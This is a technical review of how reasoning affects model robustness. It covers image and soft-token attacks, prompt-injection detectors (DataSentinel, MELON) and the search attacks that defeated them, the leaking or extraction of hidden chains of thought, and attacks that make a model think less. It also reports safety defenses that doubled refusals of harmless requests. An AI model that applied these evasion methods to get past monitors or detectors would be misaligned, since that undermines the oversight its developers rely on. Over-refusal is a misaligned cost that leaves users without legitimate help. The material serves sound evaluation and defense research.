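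A model that has to refuse harmful requests can lose ordinary performance by refusing harmless ones too. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured how often four open-weight models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones, with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not reduce both kinds of mistake in any of the models. Three became more willing to comply in general, and the fourth became more likely to refuse.

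Defenses that insert safety reminders into the reasoning had a similar drawback. One of them cut a model's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. An evaluator who reports that longer reasoning lowers attack success should therefore also report how often the model refuses harmless requests at each reasoning length.

A second difference is that a reasoning model can apply a stated rule, whereas a purifier makes an image look more typical without any information about what the attacker is not allowed to change. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic examples, the model considered following the pattern in a many-shot prompt, recognized that the examples were inside the marked text, and solved the actual problem. If reasoning generally works this way, more of it should help against unanticipated attacks.

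Ri and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the written reasoning usually determines whether a model refuses. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought to predict whether the model would refuse. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cut off chains of thought after the first 20% and sampled several answers from each. The answers from each were mostly consistent in whether they refused, and forcing the model to reason past its natural stopping point didn't change this.

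They then looked at places where the text switched between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final decision. They note that an early prediction isn't a fault in itself, because many requests are easy to judge. They also used models of moderate size and tested refusals, whereas the clearest gains in Zaremba and colleagues' study came from rules written in the prompt.

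The evidence conflicts. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort completely stopped one jailbreak on an open-weight OpenAI model, and attributes this to the model spelling out its safety policies as it reasons. But under the soft-token attack, a model stated the rule correctly in its chain of thought and gave an answer that broke it. A sensible-looking chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model will act on it.

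A third argument is that longer reasoning doesn't target a particular attack, whereas an adversarially trained classifier may fail against perturbations that its developer didn't train on. However, DiffPure doesn't target a particular attack either, and its measured robustness still fell by a third when the attacks improved. The robustness gained from longer reasoning may also depend on earlier training. On misuse requests, o1-preview and o1-mini relied on policies they had learned in safety training, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust.

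Another difference favors the attacker. A purifier replaces the image, so the classifier never receives the original, whereas a chain of thought only adds text to the prompt. The attacker's words therefore remain in the model's input while it reasons and answers, and they can influence every token of the reasoning meant to defend against them.

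## White-box image attacks on models that reason

Many language models accept images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the prompt. Ordinary users can submit images, unlike soft tokens, and an attacker with the weights can run PGD on the pixels.

### The Attack-Bard images

Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's chatbot Bard. Those researchers computed the perturbations on several substitute models, with a budget of 16/255, and relied on them to transfer to Bard. The images fooled GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, 45% of the time. They fooled o1 46% of the time at low inference compute and 39% at the highest level shown, whereas longer reasoning had reduced the success rate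 of several text attacks to nearly zero.

Even the seven-point improvement may reflect better image recognition rather than greater robustness, because longer reasoning also made o1 more accurate on the unperturbed photographs. Nobody had optimized the perturbations against o1, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

### The hypothesis

McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose an explanation in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They argue that a model resists an attack by following an instruction from the prompt or its training, such as to disregard small perturbations. Longer reasoning helps it follow the instruction. But if a perturbation has badly distorted the encoder's output, the model can't apply the instruction to the image, and further reasoning starts from false information.

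They hypothesize that inference compute adds more robustness when the components of the attacked input are closer to the training data. Adversarial training brings them closer, so models that are already robust should gain the most.

A perturbed photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, illustrates the problem. Three models with different amounts of adversarial training described the image, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from each description alone. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the coot at high effort.

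### White-box tests on three models

The three models are versions of LLaVA, an open model that connects a CLIP encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA uses an encoder fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA had much more adversarial training, at 8/255, both while its encoder trained on web data and while the whole model trained to follow instructions about images. Under attack, their average scores on four captioning and question-answering tests were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

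In the first experiment, McDonald and colleagues added an insulting sentence to a photograph of baseball players and asked each model to describe the image. The attacker wanted the model to repeat the sentence. They ran 300 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255 to minimize the attacker loss,

$$-\log P(t \mid q,\; x+\delta,\; r),$$

where $t$ is the target sentence, $q$ the prompt and $x+\delta$ the perturbed image. The last term, $r$, is an accurate description of the photograph that the researchers had already placed at the start of the model's response. A higher loss means that the attacker is further from the goal. They compared a plain request with one that told the model not to let text in the image influence its answer.

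| Model | Loss after 100 steps, without / with instruction | Loss after 300 steps, without / with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.4 / 2.9 | 2.0 / attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.0 / 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 13.5 / 21.2 | 12.4 / 21.1 |

The instruction hurt the weakest model, made little difference to the middle one and clearly raised the loss for the strongest. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the weakest model's results varied widely between them.

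However, a higher attacker loss doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed. A loss of 12.4 means that Delta2-LLaVA would write the sentence at most about four times in a million, so the attack had already failed without the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered that rate to less than once in a billion, but the experiment doesn't show that the instruction stopped an attack that would otherwise have worked. The experiment also leaves out other outputs that an attacker might want, such as a different insult.

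The benefit also depended on the researchers having written the correct description into the response, which nobody does in ordinary use. Without that description, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. When the researchers replaced it with random tokens, the instruction raised Delta2-LLaVA's loss after 300 steps only from 11.3 to 12.3. McDonald and colleagues suggest that once the description is complete, the model can follow the instruction by stopping.

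### Repeating an instruction as extra compute

These models don't reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues increased inference compute by lengthening the prompt. In one test, they asked for the shape of a soccer ball, and the attacker wanted the answer "Cube". The prompt told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, then stated $K$ times that a round soccer ball was in the grass. The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, up to a limit of 100, over four images with three questions each.

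| Model and budget | No instruction | $K=1$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| FARE-LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA, 16/255 | No success | No success | No success |
| Delta2-LLaVA, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. Delta2-LLaVA gained the most at 64/255, and FARE-LLaVA gained more at the smaller budget, where attacked images stay closer to that model's training data.

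For Delta2-LLaVA, though, most of the gain came from the first statement of the correct answer. The increase from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is not much larger than the standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4. A repeat with twice as many runs and a slightly different prompt gave a clearer increase, from 39.7 to 61.1. Random tokens helped much less, so the content of the added text matters. But the model read the correct answer five times instead of working it out, so this is a poor test of reasoning.

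An attack that needs 63 steps instead of 25 still takes little compute by the standards of vision-defense re-evaluations, which often used 200 steps or more. At 64/255, the successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA also made the ball look like a cube to human viewers, so the answer "Cube" may be a fair description of the altered image.

McDonald and colleagues reran PGD for each prompt, so the attack was adapted to the instruction, but there was no long chain of thought to adapt to.

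### Hardening the encoder of a reasoning model

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard and asked models to label the images with and without a short chain of thought. The first three models in the table chose from 30 labels, and the two larger ones from 1,000.

| Model | Clean images, without / with reasoning | Perturbed images, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% |
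| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% |

On perturbed images, only FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA had gains from reasoning that were statistically significant at the 1% level. But 200 images are too few to distinguish LLaVA-1.5's 6.5-point gain from FARE-LLaVA's 9.5-point gain. Delta2-LLaVA was about equally accurate on clean and perturbed images, so the transferred perturbations had essentially no effect on it. Its 11-point gain therefore shows that reasoning helps it recognize images, with or without an attack.

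McDonald and colleagues ran a more direct test on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason at length. They forced it to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens before labeling each Attack-Bard image. With the original encoder, accuracy rose little even with thousands of tokens. After light adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder, longer reasoning made the model significantly more accurate. For a perturbed photograph of a weevil, the fine-tuned model's chain of thought included 28 mentions of the insect's characteristic snout. The original model's included four, along with the conclusion that the snout was absent, and its label was wrong.

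More robust models did not always gain more from longer reasoning. With only one reasoning token, encoders hardened at smaller budgets were more accurate on perturbed images than those hardened at larger ones, but the model hardened at 4/255 gained little from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available gain. If so, hardening the encoder further may not make longer reasoning more useful.

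They ran white-box attacks only on models that don't reason at length. They tested the one model that does reason at length only with adversarial images transferred from other models. Test-time defenses such as hedge defense also appeared to help robust image classifiers against transferred perturbations, until Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defense. A reasoning model might do better because it can check its first impression against what it knows, such as what a weevil looks like. To find out whether this check still works when an attacker targets it, researchers would need to attack the reasoning model itself.

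### Attacks on the written reasoning

White-box image attacks on a chain of thought date back to at least 2024, when Wang, Han and colleagues published *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*. They asked three models to write at least three sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about pictures, and compared attacks aimed at different parts of the output. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on questions that it answered correctly with reasoning and without an attack.

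| Attack | A-OKVQA (common sense) | ScienceQA (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| On the answer, without reasoning | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| On the answer, with reasoning | 36.2% | 57.0% |
| On the reasoning and the answer | 21.9% | 49.3% |
| To skip the reasoning and answer wrongly | 12.0% | 22.4% |

The last attack makes the model more likely both to open its response with a standard phrase for giving the answer and to get the answer wrong. It removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit of reasoning on A-OKVQA. The remaining benefit may be real, or a better attack might remove it too.

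Targeting more of the output didn't always make the attack more effective. On the smaller MiniGPT-4 model, accuracy on A-OKVQA was 29.1% when the attack targeted both the reasoning and the answer, but 16.1% when it targeted only the answer. The attack on both may have used its perturbation budget to change sentences that didn't affect the answer, much as an attack on a detector can waste its budget on a detector that is already fooled.

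In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with PGD at 4/255. With written reasoning, the model's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 8.7% on V\*, a test of finding details in large images, and from 56.0% to 18.3% on MMStar, a broader test. The attack targeted only the model's preference for an answer just before reasoning began. It did not adapt to the chain of thought, but it still made most of the correct answers wrong.

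Chen and colleagues then swapped the reasoning between clean and perturbed images. When the model saw a perturbed MMStar image but received the reasoning it had written for the clean one, its accuracy rose from 18% to 52%. Accuracy fell from 56% to 24% when the model saw the clean image with the reasoning from the perturbed one. The clean reasoning may have revealed the answer, so the first result doesn't show that the model could recover by itself. But both results suggest that much of the attack's effect passes through the chain of thought.

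Longer reasoning chains could make such mistakes harder to correct. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that longer chains can weaken a model's reliance on the image.

Chen and colleagues also tested latent reasoning models, which compute a few intermediate vectors instead of writing text. The attack reduced the accuracy of one of these, LVR, from 72.0% to 0.3% on V\*. Replacing its intermediate vectors with zeros didn't change its accuracy on either clean or perturbed images, so the extra computation had little influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to correct an initial misreading of the image. However, their attack targets that initial reading, so the comparison favors models that can revise it. An attack on the written reasoning might reduce the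 difference.

### Robots that plan before they act

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tests attacks on three models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. DeepThinkVLA writes a plan before acting, OpenVLA-OFT acts directly, and RD-VLA repeats a computation on internal vectors 12 times. The table shows how often each model completed its task in simulation.

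| Model | No attack | One step, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | One step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 83.8% | 35.2% | 83.5% | 18.2% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | – | 0% | – | 0% |

DeepThinkVLA, the model that writes a plan, did best under ten-step PGD. But at 4/255, ten steps were no more effective against it than one, which is a standard sign of a faulty attack. In the one-step attack, Trinh and colleagues generated the plan from the clean image and held it fixed while computing the gradient. If they did the same with PGD, the gradient did not account for how the plan would change as the perturbation grew. DeepThinkVLA's 49.8% is therefore probably too high.

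Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in size, training and how they produce movements, so the plan may not explain the ranking. They tested DeepThinkVLA without its plan only under random noise, where the plan made no significant difference.

More inference compute gave RD-VLA no protection against PGD. Its success rate under the attack was 0% with 4, 8 or 12 repetitions, and the attack changed its movements by almost the same amount each time.

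A written plan might at least help a monitor detect an attack. Trinh and colleagues' monitor checked whether DeepThinkVLA's plan matched its instruction. It distinguished altered plans from normal ones almost perfectly when they replaced the object named in the plan, but did no better than chance when they also put the correct object's name back into the altered text. It was also weak against one-step image attacks, because a perturbed image changes the plan and the movements together.

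### The missing experiment

To test McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis properly, an evaluator would run PGD on the pixels of an image given to a hardened reasoning model. As with soft tokens, the evaluator would run a separate attack for each reasoning length and generate new chains of thought as the image changes. They should also try to make the model skip its reasoning.

The attacks should be untargeted, so that any wrong answer counts as a success. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) already uses untargeted white-box attacks on LLaVA with strongly hardened encoders. Evaluations should also report, with each result, the model's accuracy on clean images at the same reasoning length.

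## Deciding what the attacker knows, from secret defenses to hidden reasoning

Developers often object to white-box tests, arguing that real attackers have neither the model's weights nor the details of the defense. Whether an evaluator should accept this objection depends on what the developer keeps secret and how likely it is to stay secret.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of design rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The modern form of this rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. An army can replace a leaked key the same day, but if its security depends on a secret design, a leak forces it to replace the whole system.

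Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even if attackers can only send queries. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

Adding fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions if the evaluation lets the attacker know the noise's distribution. Adding a fixed random vector to the classifier's output does not meet both. Suppose an attacker expects scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for an image, and the defended system returns 2.3 and 0.6. The attacker can subtract to find the secret vector, (0.3, −0.4), and remove it from every other answer.

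A model's weights also make a poor key, because replacing them means training the model again.

### MagNet and the secret autoencoder

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) defends a classifier with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. These autoencoders are trained only on normal images, so they should reproduce adversarial images less well. Detectors reject an image if its reconstruction differs too much from the original, or if the classifier's output changes too much after reconstruction. A "reformer" replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification.

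Meng and Chen first tested an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. On CIFAR-10, MagNet rejected or correctly classified at least 76% of the adversarial images from each of ten attacks. When they ran a strong attack on the reformer and classifier together, every adversarial image succeeded.

Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, concluded that white-box attacks were too hard to stop, so they borrowed the idea of randomness from cryptography. They trained eight autoencoders, penalizing them for resembling each other, and had MagNet pick one at random as its reformer. They tested this against what they called a graybox attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters. Accuracy was about 0% when the attacker had prepared the image for the autoencoder in use, above 90% when the image was prepared for a different one, and about 81% when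 MagNet picked at random.

The last figure follows from the other two. The attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. Eight options make a very small key, so an attacker who can try repeatedly will soon guess it.

Adding autoencoders would help only if perturbations designed for some of them kept failing on the rest. A perturbation that fools one network often fools another, whereas a wrong cipher key is no help in reading a message. Meng and Chen's test understated this risk because their attack aimed for images that only just fooled one autoencoder, which transfer badly to others. They chose to attack this way because they had removed the detectors, which catch the more confident attacks.

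Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for an image $x'$ that would defeat all of them. They minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

The first sum pushes the classifier to assign the output of each reformer $R_j$ to a chosen wrong class by a safe margin. The second keeps the score of each detector $D_j$ below its threshold $\tau_j$. Carlini and Wagner set their thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, ten times as many as MagNet rejects, so that an image that passed their detectors would probably pass MagNet's too.

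They then tried the images on a MagNet with different autoencoders, whose parameters were secret from the attacker. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. With the defense, the average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an attacker could get past MagNet without even knowing about it, by computing perturbations on the undefended classifier and measuring their size differently.

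If developers assume a graybox attacker, Carlini and Wagner advise them to train a second copy of their defense and compute the attack on that copy.

### Two secrets in defenses against prompt injection

Known-answer detection uses a secret string to find prompt injections. Before the main model processes a web page, a second language model receives the page with an instruction to repeat the string and ignore the page. If the second model doesn't repeat the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the page instead, and the detector flags the page.

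Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the method by fine-tuning the second model to be easier to divert, so that it would react to subtler injections. Their training alternated between optimizing injections to evade the detector and updating the detector to catch them. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed the attacker had the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction, and lacked only the random string. In their tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms. They acknowledged that it was less effective when the attacker wanted the model to do the user's own task but get the wrong answer.

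Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. The user wanted the main model to do one of two tasks, judging a text's sentiment or detecting spam, and the attacker wanted it to do the other. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense.

The random string is easy to replace, but the attack didn't need to extract it. An injection works whenever the second model still repeats the string and the main model obeys the attacker. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) attributes the weakness to the structure of known-answer detection and concludes that fine-tuning can't easily remove it. A legitimate secret therefore protects a system only if the attacker needs it to succeed.

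MELON, a defense for AI agents by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), checks whether the agent's actions still depend on the user's request:

1. Let the agent propose its next tool call, such as sending an email, but don't carry it out yet.
2. Show the same model the retrieved text again, with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as to summarize the text.
3. Stop the agent if its proposed call closely resembles any call from the neutral runs.

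If the model tries to send the same email without the user's request, the instruction probably came from the retrieved text. The check roughly doubles the number of model calls. On 629 combinations of user tasks and injections, Zhu and colleagues found that MELON reduced the average attack success rate against Llama-3.3-70B from 28.5% to 1.3%. They used four fixed wordings for the injections.

They also give a mathematical bound for a version with $n$ neutral requests. If $\mu$ is the expected similarity between the real and neutral runs under attack, and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold, the chance of missing the attack is at most

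$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the bound is about 0.03%. But it holds only if $\mu$ is above $\theta$, and an attacker who knows the design will try to make the two runs differ. If that brings $\mu$ below $\theta$, adding more neutral requests makes an alarm less likely.

Nasr and colleagues, who also broke ten defenses that don't depend on a secret, found such injections with an automated search. Without any information about the defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, because some of the injections happened to work only in the real run. When they gave the search full information about MELON, it targeted this difference and succeeded 95% of the time.

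Keeping MELON's design secret would thus have lowered the attack success rate by only 19 points. Most of the increase from the original 1.3% came from searching for new injections instead of reusing fixed ones. Changing the neutral request probably wouldn't help much either, since an attack can exploit the absence of the user's request, whatever replaces it.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the chain

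Hiding a model's chain of thought could protect the model by keeping an attacker from seeing how close a failed prompt came to working and from reading anything sensitive in the chain. Zaremba and colleagues tested models whose chains were hidden, while Wu, Xiang and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker can read the chain.

They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, setting the length of the chain of thought to values from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a chain reached the set length, they inserted a marker that ended the reasoning and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model began to end its reasoning earlier, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

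The three tasks were as follows:

- **Prompt injection:** 500 prompts contained an unrelated question planted in the data, for instance what books are made of. The instructions told the model to ignore anything in the data that looked like an instruction.
- **Prompt extraction:** 570 prompts tried to make the model reveal a password from its confidential instructions.
- **Harmful requests:** 450 requests covered 45 categories, and another language model judged whether the tested model had refused.

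Wu and colleagues first scored only the final answer, then only the chain of thought. In the second case, they counted a failure if the unwanted content appeared in the chain of thought, whatever the final answer was. The table shows how robustness, the share of prompts without a failure, changed between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Final answer scored | Chain of thought scored |
|---|---|---|
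| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by about 60% |
| Harmful requests | Little change; Qwen3-8B stayed near 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The figures in the middle column may be too high, because Wu and colleagues used fixed prompts and didn't tailor their attacks to the models' reasoning. In the injection task, they planted a question without trying to persuade the model to answer it.

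### The bound and its assumption

Wu and colleagues explain the falls in the last column with a short argument. Let $E_L$ be the event that at least one unwanted token appears among the first $L$ tokens of the chain. A chain that contains such a token in its first 100 tokens also contains it in its first 200, so the probability of $E_L$ can't fall as $L$ grows. If every token also carries a risk of at least $p$, whatever came before it, then

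$$\Pr[E_L] \geq 1-(1-p)^L.$$

This is the formula for repeated attempts at a jailbreak, with tokens in place of attempts. If $p$ is 0.0001, or one in 10,000, it gives:

| Length of the chain | Chance of at least one unwanted token |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% |
| 4,000 tokens | 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80% |

The first part of the argument is sound but weak. It applies to any word, so a longer chain is also more likely to contain "however". It also assumes that the longer chain continues the shorter one. This is roughly true when the evaluator cuts chains off at a limit, but a model set to a higher reasoning effort may write a different chain from the start.

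The second part depends on a minimum risk that stays the same throughout the chain. A language model gives almost every token some probability, but the probability of producing a particular password may be too small to matter even over 16,000 tokens. The risk may also change as the model reasons. It could be highest at the beginning, when many models restate the prompt, and much lower once the model has decided to refuse.

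Suppose the risk of an unwanted token starts at 0.001 per token and halves every 500 tokens. The chance of at least one unwanted token is then about 9% after 100 tokens and 42% after 1,000, but it never exceeds about 51%, however long the chain.

The results on harmful requests suggest that the risk per token varies. If it were constant and the same for every request, a model with 90% robustness at 100 tokens would have practically none at 16,000, and even one that started at 99% would drop to 20%. Wu and colleagues measured falls of only 20% to 40%. Some requests probably carry much more risk than others, or the risk declines as the chain continues.

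The injection results are closer to what a constant risk per token would produce. A fall from 100% to 90% in the first 100 tokens implies a risk of about 0.001 per token, which would bring robustness below 20% after about 1,500 tokens and close to zero by 16,000. The reported figure, "below 20%", doesn't rule this out. But the formula is more useful for illustrating how small risks can add up than for forecasting how a particular model will behave.

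### What counts as a success for the attacker

The two sets of results are compatible because they use different definitions of failure. A model can write the planted question's answer in its chain of thought and still give the user a correct response that ignores the question. Wu and colleagues count that run as a success when they score the answer and as a failure when they score the chain.

They point out that how much the chain matters in practice depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer or make the model act, so a mention in the chain does little harm by itself. The steepest reported fall, from 90% to below 20%, is therefore the least worrying. In prompt extraction, a password in a visible chain is as useful to the attacker as one in the answer. A visible chain can also contain usable instructions for a crime, even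 if the model refuses in its answer.

The best measure of leaked information is how often it appears in either the final answer or the reasoning chain. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) uses this measure for confidential personal records. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced the share of replies with a leak in the final answer from 55% to 42%, but with reasoning on, 65% had a leak in the answer or the chain. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed them in the answer or the chain. Telling models not to repeat personal data while reasoning didn't significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only in the chain.

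Two earlier studies found the same pattern. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested models as personal assistants with access to private data. With more reasoning, the models became more cautious in their answers but wrote more of the private data in their chains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studied agents that can infer sensitive information by combining harmless pieces from several tools. Reasoning reduced the average leak rate in final responses across four models from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some chains revealed a sensitive conclusion that the response left out.

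### Tool calls during reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought doesn't help if the model can call tools while it reasons, because a tool call takes effect whether or not anyone can read the reasoning around it.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 prompts in which retrieved text tried to trigger a particular tool call. The robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with a 100-token limit to about 87% with an 8,000-token limit. These figures are consistent with a constant risk of about 1.7 in 100,000 per token, but two points aren't enough to establish that the risk is constant.

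The experiment only simulated tool use. The models hadn't learned to call tools while reasoning, so Wu and colleagues prompted them to write calls in a special format and counted the unsafe ones. A model trained to use tools might be more careful or make more calls. A model limited to 100 tokens also has little room to write any call, so its perfect score may not reflect resistance to the attack.

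### How well developers can hide the chain

The largest developers no longer show users the full chain of thought. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned it in encrypted form, with either a summary or no readable text. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Google's Gemini shows summaries and that OpenAI keeps the raw chain for monitoring. Developers hide the chain partly because competitors can use detailed chains to train their own models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole chain, and Wu and colleagues noted in 2025 that xAI's commercial service for Grok also exposed the reasoning.

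Hidden reasoning has also leaked. Wu and colleagues report that participants in a public contest to reveal the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models of all three large developers, including hazardous information the models had omitted from their visible answers. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted reasoning from five leading proprietary models.

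Neither team could confirm that the recovered text was exact without the originals. Both compared its length with the length the provider reported, and the lengths often matched closely. Panfilov and colleagues informed the providers and proposed fixes, so the weakness they used may no longer exist.

A hidden chain of thought is a poor secret by Carlini and colleagues' two conditions. Attackers have extracted it by querying the system, and a developer can't replace what a leaked chain has revealed, such as instructions for making a weapon, the way they could change a leaked password.

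Evaluators should therefore show the attacker a reasoning model's chain, even if the product hides it, and let the attacker use it to improve the next prompt. Wu and colleagues used fixed prompts, so they couldn't measure how much this helps the attacker. It could make longer reasoning easier to attack even when the attacker cares only about the final answer. Evaluators should also report separately how often the attack succeeds through the answer, through the chain and through tool calls.

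## Checking that the model spends the compute, and spends it well

DiffPure runs its denoising network 100 times on every image, whatever the image contains. But how long a reasoning model thinks depends on its input, so an attacker who writes part of that input can influence how much computation the model does.

An attacker may want the model to think less, so that it answers before it detects the attack. An attacker can also make the model think more, which is a denial-of-service attack because it costs the provider money and delays other users, even if every answer stays correct. An evaluator should measure this separately from any loss of robustness. A model can also think for a long time about something that doesn't help it resist the attack.

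### Image networks that stop early

A multi-exit network is an image classifier with extra classifiers attached to its inner layers. If one of these is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's prediction and skips the remaining layers. Easy images therefore take less computation than hard ones.

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) scored early-exit networks by their efficacy, which is close to 1 if most images exit almost immediately and 0 if none exits early. They first tried using PGD to increase the average loss across all the exits. On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 10%, but efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The attack had made the early classifiers confidently wrong, so the network used less compute.

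Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes every exit unsure. If $F_i$ is the prediction at exit $i$ of $K$ and $\bar{y}$ gives every class the same probability, the attack looks for the perturbation

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \leq 0.03}\; \sum_{0<i<K} L\big(F_i(x+v),\, \bar{y}\big).$$

A uniform prediction has the lowest possible confidence, so the image passes every exit. Efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and accuracy fell to 13%.

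An attack can damage a network's efficacy without doing as much damage to its accuracy. When Hong and colleagues shifted $\bar{y}$ slightly toward the correct class, the network kept 81% accuracy but had an efficacy of only 0.02, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

Adversarial training helped only partly. It raised efficacy under DeepSloth to about 0.33, but lowered it on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61. A network trained only on DeepSloth images had higher efficacy on both kinds of images, but one version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 14%.

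### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a model use as much time or energy as possible, without making the inputs larger. Most image classifiers do nearly the same calculation for every image, so the attack could only reduce the number of zeros in the calculation, which some specialized chips skip. This raised energy use by 1% to 3%.

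Language models were far more vulnerable. Unfamiliar strings split into more tokens than ordinary words of the same length, and a translation model keeps writing until it produces an end marker. Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the inputs that have used the most energy so far. Its inputs of size 15 increased the energy used for English-to-German translation about 30 times, while random strings increased it by about 50%.

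They also attacked Microsoft Azure's commercial translator with 50-character inputs, and the response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. A limit on the number of requests doesn't prevent this, because the attacker makes each request use more compute instead of sending more requests.

### Making a reasoning model think less

Zaremba and colleagues tested a "think less" attack found by human testers. They built it into a many-shot prompt with 64 examples and compared it with an ordinary many-shot prompt. The attack substantially reduced o1-mini's reasoning and was much more successful than the ordinary prompt. It had a weaker effect on o1-preview, although they warn that another wording might work better.

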